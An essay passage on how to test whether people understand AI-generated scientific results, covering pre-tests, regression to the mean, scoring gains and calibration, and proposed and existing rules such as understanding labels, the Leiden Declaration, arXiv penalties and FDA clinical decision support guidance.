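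So AI use can make people feel they understand more or less, and a tester can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating. Asking people how familiar they are with a topic isn't a safe substitute for a pre-test. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people answered questions about human-written summaries and about interactive summaries that an AI system wrote for them. People who said they knew the topic better tended to score lower on both. This could be chance, because the study had few people and many comparisons, but it doesn't support sorting people by what they say they know.

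### Help that suits one group

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, looked for differences between weak and strong readers. They had 195 people aged 18 to 22 read five passages from the ACT, an American college entrance exam. Each person read one passage without AI and each of the other four with a different AI tool, in random order. One tool replaced the passage with a summary, and another was a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed the passage by asking the reader questions. After each passage, people answered ten multiple-choice questions without access to the whole text.

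The researchers grouped the readers in two ways, by their score on the passage without AI and by their earlier score on the SAT or ACT:

| Group | No AI | Summary | Socratic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score on the no-AI passage | 44.9% | 55.4% | 63.0% |
| Higher score on the no-AI passage | 82.5% | 66.5% | 76.3% |
| Lower SAT or ACT score | 66.2% | 61.5% | 71.7% |
| Higher SAT or ACT score | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.1% |

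Etkin and colleagues conclude that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. The top two rows seem to support this strongly, but in those rows one score, from ten questions on a single passage, both sorts the readers and serves as the baseline for their improvement. Anyone who scored low on that passage through bad luck counts as a weak reader and will probably do better on the next one, with or without AI.

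This regression to the mean can be large. Suppose every reader had a 70% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. About 35% of them would score below seven, averaging 54%, and the rest would average 79%. On the next passage, both groups would average 70%. The "weaker" readers would seem to have gained 16 points and the "stronger" ones to have lost nine, although no one's ability had changed.

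Etkin and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.785 between people's scores without AI and how much the tools helped them. Much of this correlation is automatic, because the benefit is the score with AI minus the score without it. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would still be −0.71.

The bottom two rows don't have this problem because the SAT and ACT scores come from a separate test. In those rows, weaker readers no longer gain from the summary. With the chatbot, weaker readers still gain 5.5 points and stronger readers lose 4.4, though that loss could be due to chance. The clearest harm to stronger readers comes from the summary, which probably left out details needed to answer the questions.

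This is modest evidence for what education researchers call the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping experts or gets in their way. Etkin and colleagues suggest that strong readers already understand the passage and that the chatbot may distract them. Something similar could happen with an AI-generated proof. A number theorist who must first read an introduction to the zeta function may be skimming by the time the new material begins, and miss questions she could have answered if she had read only the new material. Letting experts read a shorter version would help them, but if they then scored higher than beginners, some of the difference might come from the version they read.

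### Questions that measure something else

Experts can often answer questions about a new result from general knowledge, as a radio engineer could if asked what happens to a chip's notch when both signal routes get longer. A beginner may get the same question wrong without being confused about the physics. Consider two wordings:

- Does the notch move up or down in frequency if both routes become electrically longer?
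- This chip blocks one frequency almost completely. If both metal paths get longer, does the blocked frequency go up or down?

Someone who doesn't know what a notch is can only guess at the first question. The second describes the same effect in ordinary words. But plain wording can reveal the answer. If the tester adds that the chip blocks the frequency because signals on the two paths cancel, the question no longer tests whether people know the reason.

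Experts usually write these questions, and they are poor judges of which words will confuse beginners. In *The curse of knowledge when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023), people who studied a set of facts became worse at predicting whether novices would know them. Their predictions didn't improve when the researchers made them rely less on their own knowledge, even though relying on it too much is the usual explanation for the error. The paper concludes that people who have learned something lack good clues about what others know. So asking an expert to imagine being a beginner probably won't help much. Watching a few beginners think aloud as they try the questions should work better.

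A question can also be unfairly hard for experts from some backgrounds. For example, the question about Lean's value for the zeta function at 1 favours programmers who use Lean over number theorists who don't. Test designers call this differential item functioning, which means that equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

To check whether a question favours one group, a tester compares people from each group who have the same score on the other questions. If 80% of these programmers get the Lean question right and only 40% of the number theorists do, the question is probably measuring experience with Lean. It then belongs in a test of the formal statement but not in a test of the proof's main idea. The comparison fails if most of the other questions also favour programmers, because then equal scores don't mean equal understanding.

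### Three ways to score an improvement

Suppose an expert scores 80% before reading an explanation and 85% after it, while a beginner goes from 20% to 50%. There are at least three ways to compare them. The last one divides each person's gain by the most they could have gained:

share of possible gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

| Measure | Expert | Beginner | Conclusion |
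|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 5 points | 30 points | The beginner learned six times as much |
| Final score | 85% | 50% | The expert understands much more |
| Share of possible gain | 5/20 = 25% | 30/80 = 37.5% | The beginner learned somewhat more |

The ceiling effect makes the expert's raw gain look small. The share of possible gain allows for this, but it is very sensitive to luck near the top of the scale. On a 20-question test, the expert went from 16 correct answers to 17, and the beginner went from 4 to 10. One more correct answer would have raised the expert's share from 25% to 50%, ahead of the beginner's 37.5%, and one fewer would have cut it to zero. One more correct answer would have raised the beginner's share only to about 44%.

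Final scores and gains can also lead to different conclusions in real data. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) compared ordinary AI-written science news with articles from a model trained to help readers learn. People who read the trained model's articles answered more questions correctly afterwards, but their improvement over their scores before reading was not significantly larger. Reporting only the final scores would make the training look more successful than reporting only the gains.

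All three measures also treat every question as worth the same. Suppose that 14 of the 20 questions cover background and only six cover the AI's result, and that the correct answers fall like this:

| | Expert before | Expert after | Beginner before | Beginner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (14 questions) | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| The new result (6 questions) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 4 | 10 |

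The beginner has learned a lot of useful background but, as far as this test can show, nothing about the new result. The expert has either learned one thing about the result or made one lucky guess. Someone who saw only the total scores might wrongly conclude that the beginner had learned more about the AI's result.

### Few experts, and markers who know less

For many new results, only a few people have the background to study them in depth. If five specialists average 85% and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for specialists in general could plausibly be up to about 12 points higher or lower. With 50 specialists, the margin would be about three points. The chess study had only four grandmasters, and even fewer people may be able to follow a particular step of the Riemann proof.

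A small group also makes it hard to develop the test. The multiple-choice proof tests required a large sample of students to identify bad questions. If a tester tries the questions on all five specialists, nobody is left to take the finished test. Trying them on students instead doesn't help much, since a question that separates good students from weak ones may be trivial for every specialist.

Even with an answer key, the marker may know less than the person taking the test. A specialist might reply that the proof still works with a weaker version of one of its hypotheses. If this isn't in the marking scheme, a cautious marker will take off points for what may be the best answer anyone has given. A marker who is in awe of the specialist may accept the claim even if it is wrong. Specialists could mark one another's answers, but people who trained together may share the same mistakes.

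Later evidence can sometimes replace an examiner's judgment. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their plans or predictions before they see the results, to expose illusions of understanding. A physicist could record how she expects a detector's sensitivity to change when a part changes, before anyone runs the simulation. Her prediction can then prove wrong even if she knows more than everyone who might have marked her explanation. This method doesn't help with questions that no later measurement will settle, such as why a proof needs a certain step.

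### What a tester can do about it

Matched pre-tests help most when the tester compares people with others of similar background, checking separately for experts and beginners whether the explanation helped more than no explanation would have. The tester should sort people into these groups with a different test from the one that measures their gains, to avoid the problem in the ACT study. This takes more questions and time. A pre-test can also show people what to look for in the explanation, which inflates the gain. The tester could measure that effect by having a random half of the group skip the pre-test, but five specialists are too few to split.

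The tester can keep experts from relying on what they already knew by writing questions whose answers depend on the new result. In the best questions, an expert's first guess is likely to be wrong. For the gravitational-wave detectors, a tester could ask what improves the response at low frequencies, since the odd-looking arms are a tempting wrong answer. The tester has to try such questions on experts who haven't seen the result, who are hard to find. The questions also stop working once the result is famous, because specialists then know the answers without having worked through it. Beginners will get nearly all of these questions wrong, whatever they have learned.

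Layered questions let one test serve both groups. The test could begin with vocabulary, move on to the general idea, end with the new result, and score each layer separately. Experts could skip the early layers after a few correct answers. In the example above, separate scores would have shown that the beginner had progressed only on the background. Scores on short layers are noisy, though. Someone who knows half the material behind a six-question layer will usually get two to four questions right, but about one time in five will get fewer or more. Early questions can also give away the answers to later ones unless people have to submit each layer before seeing the next.

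Confidence ratings measure calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches their performance. After each answer, people say how likely it is to be right. If an expert is 90% sure on average and gets 85% right, she is overconfident by five percentage points. If a beginner is 80% sure on average and gets 50% right, he is overconfident by 30 points, which matters a great deal if he is about to act on what he thinks he knows.

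People may exaggerate their confidence to look good, but a scoring rule can remove the incentive. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is right 60% of the time and says so has an average penalty of 0.24, which rises to 0.33 if they claim to be 90% sure. Participants need some practice with the rule before their ratings are informative. The ratings also have to accompany a test score, because a beginner who knows nothing about a proof and admits it will be perfectly calibrated.

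Luck can also distort comparisons of calibration between groups. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression to the mean explains part of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves, though researchers disagree about how much. People who score badly by chance will look overconfident because bad luck lowers their scores but not their self-ratings. The tester can reduce this distortion by using one set of questions to sort people by ability and another to measure their calibration.

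Testers may also be able to improve people's calibration before the test. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) proposes giving learners tasks after an explainer video to show them what they haven't yet understood. Going by Rozenblit and Keil's results, asking people to write an explanation and then rate themselves again would probably have some of the same effect. But if the tasks resemble the test, a higher score may partly reflect practice.

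Finally, the pass mark can depend on what the person has to do. A technician who installs an AI-designed chip needs to know its operating limits but may never need to adapt it to a new frequency. An engineer who will modify the chip needs to know both its limits and how to adapt it. An overall pass mark of 70% could pass a technician who got every question about operating limits wrong, so it is safer to set a separate mark for each kind of question that matters to the role.

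Someone then has to justify each of those pass marks, and short tests will pass or fail the wrong people fairly often. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, a person who could answer 75% of all such questions would fail about one time in five, and a person who could answer only 65% would pass about two times in five. A longer test would reduce both errors, but the few specialists who could take it may not have the time.

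## Rules that ask for understanding

A pass mark has an effect only when an institution acts on it, for example by printing a label on a paper or exempting a product from review. In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni proposed such a label for the scientific record, to show whether any human can explain why a result found by AI holds.

They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI does the main work of research better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and greater efficiency. Their case for understanding is meant to hold even after AI stops making the mistakes it makes today, unlike guidance that relies on those mistakes. They argue that a society that can't explain the things it relies on can't notice when those things go wrong or decide together what to do with them.

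### Three dimensions

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it when necessary. Capability retention means that a community keeps up the skills involved, so that it could continue without any particular AI system. For an AI-generated proof, this includes being able to reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems. They think people can often still comprehend AI's results, and that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to weaken critical assessment and capability retention.

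These abilities belong to a research community, so no single person needs all of them. But Heidari and Mohseni accept Boyd's warning that group understanding is empty if no member has to grasp anything. They therefore require that this grasp be spread among human members and that each generation pass it on to the next, so an archive of excellent explanations that nobody has read would not count.

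### Four rules for the gap

A finding can pass its field's checks years before anyone can explain it. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings:

1. Labelling: authors who report a result found by AI say whether any human can explain it.
2. Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
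4. Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should pursue.

Under the priority rule, a new drug would normally come before an isolated theorem, because a wrong guess about how the drug works could hurt patients.

Number theorists already have something like the dependence rule. For decades they have written "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" at the start of theorems that depend on it. That phrase means the theorem might be false, while the proposed warning would mean the theorem is safe to use but rests on something nobody can explain. The warning could easily get lost after one step, though. If paper B relies on an unexplained result and includes the warning, someone writing paper C who cites only B may not think to repeat it.

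Heidari and Mohseni also suggest using the size of the gap as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI. Suppose a field used to verify 100 findings a year and understand 80 of them, and with AI it verifies 1,000 and understands 150. The share it understands has fallen from 80% to 15%, but the number it understands has nearly doubled. If most of the other 850 are minor, the low share is not very worrying. A count of unexplained findings that other work depends on would probably be more useful.

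### Labelling one result

Suppose a paper had reported the Jacobian counterexample on 19 July, the day of the announcement, and its authors couldn't yet say why the determinant is constant. The paper's label might have read: "Verified by computer algebra. No one we know of can explain why it works."

The standard for comprehension requires somebody to explain the map, as Tao did two days later by treating it as the multiplication of two polynomials. The standard for critical assessment requires mathematicians to be able to find a fault in the map or in Tao's account if there were one. One way is to check the scaling symmetry, which rules out certain wrong terms. Capability retention requires people who can rebuild the map and use its idea elsewhere without Claude. Van den Essen's derivation is decent evidence that such people exist, and Gao's AI-assisted counterexamples are weaker evidence.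 Eventually, some of these people would also have to teach the idea to students.

The counterexample would probably have been labeled "understood" within weeks, while the Riemann proof would still be labeled "verified". But Tao's account leaves one coincidence unexplained, and a yes-or-no label can't show that. Heidari and Mohseni themselves say that understanding comes in degrees. Readers would learn more from a label that added "except why only one kind of slice works" than from either word alone.

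Their wording also leaves a loophole. The label reports whether *any* human can explain the result, but the definition of an understood finding also requires that the community can defend and contest it. One person with a good explanation satisfies the label's wording but perhaps not the definition. They also don't say who would update the label if an explanation came after the paper was published, though they want labels that a computer can read, which would at least make updating practical.

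### Testing people instead of policing their use of AI

Many proposed rules concern how researchers use AI, such as a rule that they form their own interpretation of the data before asking a model for one. Nobody can see whether a researcher follows such a rule, so those who ignore it can use a better tool with almost no risk of being caught.

Heidari and Mohseni therefore want to rely on occasions when researchers already have to answer questions and a false claim to understand a result can come to light: qualifying examinations, job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers. For doctoral students, they recommend oral defences of methods, analyses performed live, and critiques of unfamiliar work. They reserve rules about the process for courses, examinations and supervised training, where a teacher can watch. They also recommend that beginners do the skill-building parts of research without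 AI until they are competent, based partly on the experiment in which programmers using AI learned less about a new library.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. He gives one for his own essay, for which a model looked up facts and legal precedents and reminded him of words he could define but not recall. Such an account may help a referee decide what to check, but it doesn't show what the author understands. An author may have studied a proof written entirely by AI until they could teach it, or used no AI and copied a lemma from a textbook without following it. Heidari and Mohseni also want disclosures, with the labels attached. They would also have authors separate the references they have read and understood from those they have only skimmed, and an examiner could test whether an author understood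 a reference with a single question.

Their own disclosure illustrates the difference. Claude suggested the original wording of their central definition and later used Mohseni's outline to draft the section on verified and understood findings. Readers have to take this history on trust. By the paper's own standard, it matters more whether Mohseni and Heidari can defend the section without Claude. Heidari presented an earlier version of the paper at a department lunch and revised it after questions, which comes closer to the test they recommend. But Claude drafted the section on labels after that talk.

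### The case against

If AI could cure a disease years sooner, holding back the cure until people understood it would let patients die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules cover which results can be recorded as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. A drug that works in trials could go to patients with the label "verified" while researchers continued to study its mechanism.

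They propose a separate track for emergencies in which even the research should skip the work of understanding. It requires exceptional stakes, a democratic decision by the people affected or their representatives, disclosure, and priority for explaining the results afterwards. A vote may be too slow in an epidemic unless a government has prepared in advance. They also concede that money spent explaining a drug that already works still can't go towards finding the next one. The objection is therefore much weaker when applied to using results, but not when applied to funding the work of explaining them.

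Scientists already rely on specialists whose work they can't follow, so relying on AI may seem no different. Ortmann argues in the philosophy journal *Synthese* that established reliability is enough. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when you rely on a specialist, somebody in the community still understands the work and can be questioned and held to account. But people can question an AI system too, often for longer than a busy specialist would allow. Accountability is the stronger objection, because a specialist who gives a bad answer risks their reputation and an AI system currently doesn't.

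This leads to the suggestion that AI systems should count as members of the scientific community, in which case a proof that only Claude could explain would already be understood. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science, as they define it, aims at human understanding, so an AI member's understanding wouldn't contribute to it. Someone who thinks science aims at understanding by anyone, human or not, will say that this definition assumes the conclusion. Heidari and Mohseni's appeal to self-government is stronger, because people can't contest a policy based on reasons that only a machine understands. They also allow that AI systems could become members later. Communities have changed their membership rules before, and it would be hard to exclude AI systems if they could one day answer for their claims.

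Scientists have always lost some understanding of the methods they use. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni point out that when most people stopped doing a task, the knowledge usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. AI can take over a task and leave no human with the knowledge needed to do it, and it can also take over the checking that would have revealed the loss. Universities could investigate how often this happens by listing the skills a field depends on and finding out whether anyone in the field still has each one.

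### A label without a test

The biggest practical difficulty is that the proposal names places to test people but doesn't specify the questions, the pass mark, or how many people must pass before a result counts as understood.

The four places also differ in what they can show. A candidate in an oral examination has to answer alone, but an author can have an AI system write the whole reply to a reviewer. *AI to Learn 2.0* has a scale for evidence of a person's ability that makes this clearer:

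| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No demonstration that a reviewer can attribute to the person |
| 1 | The person's own report, or a rehearsed account that nobody questions |
| 2 | A successful explanation of the central reasoning, with the permitted aids stated |
| 3 | Success at applying, diagnosing or transferring the idea on a controlled task |

A written reply to a reviewer might reach only level 0, a prepared lecture without questions level 1, and a talk with good questions level 2. Seine Shintani, who wrote the scale, suggests requiring level 2 for a limited explanation with little at stake, and level 3 when someone will do consequential work independently. For the Jacobian counterexample, level 3 could mean adapting the construction in front of an examiner. Someone still has to write the task and decide what counts as success. Shintani adds that using the scale for grading or certification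 requires separate evidence that it is valid for that purpose.

One person passing a good test shows that a human can explain the result, but no test can show that nobody can. A negative label should therefore include a date and report only that nobody had come forward by then.

### Rules already in force or on paper

No journal seems to have adopted the labels so far, but several existing rules come close to requiring understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) gives recommendations for mathematicians and their institutions. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, holds authors responsible for anything AI wrote in their papers. US law exempts some medical software from regulation if it lets clinicians review the basis of its recommendations.

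| Rule | What would count as evidence | Who has to understand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and Mohseni's label | Answers under questioning | Members of the research community | Examiners, reviewers and colleagues |
| Leiden Declaration | A human description of the central argument, if an organisation asks for one | The authors, by implication | Nobody, unless a journal or society adopts the rule |
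| arXiv policy | Nothing specified, though a fake reference counts against the authors | Every author answers for the whole paper | Volunteer moderators |
| US medical software condition | The information the software gives the clinician | The clinician, who must be able to review it | Nobody routinely tests clinicians |

### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and its 16 authors published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It describes proofs as giving both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It says that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument.

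Its recommendations to individual mathematicians are mostly about disclosing their tools, crediting earlier work, and accepting that only the human authors are responsible for correctness. An author could do all of this for a proof they don't understand, by checking it in Lean and taking responsibility for the result. The advice to organisations comes closest to requiring understanding. It suggests that they "might" demand human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Such a description would be fairly weak evidence of understanding, since a language model can write it and an author can sign it. A journal could strengthen the requirement by asking one author to explain the description to an editor by video call.

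The declaration has no enforcement body. De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that AI companies have ignored many of its guidelines, including those on open science and human authorship.

### Authors who sign for what AI wrote

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, clarified the penalties for careless use of AI. As FlowingData (2026) reports, each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced, and a paper with unchecked AI output can lead to a one-year ban. arXiv doesn't ban the use of AI.

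According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before penalizing an author, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover AI-generated instruction to fill in the real numbers. A section chair has to confirm each penalty, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

An invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the paper, but authors can get every reference right and still be unable to explain any of their paper. Research cited by The Next Web found a fake reference in about one paper in 277 in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. If the same rate applied to arXiv, about 146 of the roughly 40,000 papers submitted in September would have contained one. Readers would learn almost nothing from the references about whether the other papers' authors understood their work.

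arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, almost double the figure two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Interviewing authors for ten minutes about each paper would take more than 6,700 hours, or a month's work for about 42 full-time examiners, each of whom would have to know the field. arXiv relies on volunteers. Since 1 October it has limited how many papers each author can submit, which Boboris describes as a stopgap. Heidari and Mohseni think such limits will be necessary to preserve human review.

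### Software that a doctor can review

The US condition is the only one of these rules with the force of law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria. For instance, it can't analyse medical images or signals, and it has to support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The fourth criterion is that it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

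FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in force since 29 January, explains how a developer can meet this criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and any data missing for the current patient. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

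In two of the FDA's examples, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for a patient. The program for cancer passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports and points out which studies best match the patient. The program for depression fails because it does neither. In another example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the cases resemble her own patients, or which factors led to the advice.

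So the "basis" of a recommendation is mainly the evidence behind it, and much less how the algorithm works. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, the condition is closer to critical assessment than to comprehension. A doctor who doesn't know how a neural network produces a ranking can still notice that none of the studies included anyone over 80.

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alarm would fail no matter how well the developer explained it. The agency also worries about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under pressure. According to the National Law Review, the new guidance moves most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the criterion about supporting a professional's judgement to this one.

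Nobody has to show that doctors carry out the review. The law concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A doctor could have links to every study and never open one. This is more worrying because software that meets the condition falls outside the FDA's supervision. Heidari and Mohseni want people to understand findings that have already passed their checks, but here the chance that a doctor will understand the advice is part of the reason for not checking the software as a device.

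A developer could test whether the explanatory material helps doctors catch mistakes by showing them recommendations for 20 invented patients. Ten of the recommendations would be wrong for a reason visible on the screen, such as a missing potassium result, so a doctor who accepted all 20 would be right ten times. Some of the doctors, chosen at random, would see the same recommendations without the explanatory material. If both groups caught the same number of mistakes, the material would not be helping, however clear it looked.

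The FDA's latest ideas concern testing the software instead. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering an assessment of the device's competence, loosely modelled on how clinicians earn credentials. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups are discussing regulated devices, not the exempt software, but if clinicians are poorly placed to evaluate an AI tool, a plain-language summary may not be enough to let them review its advice either.
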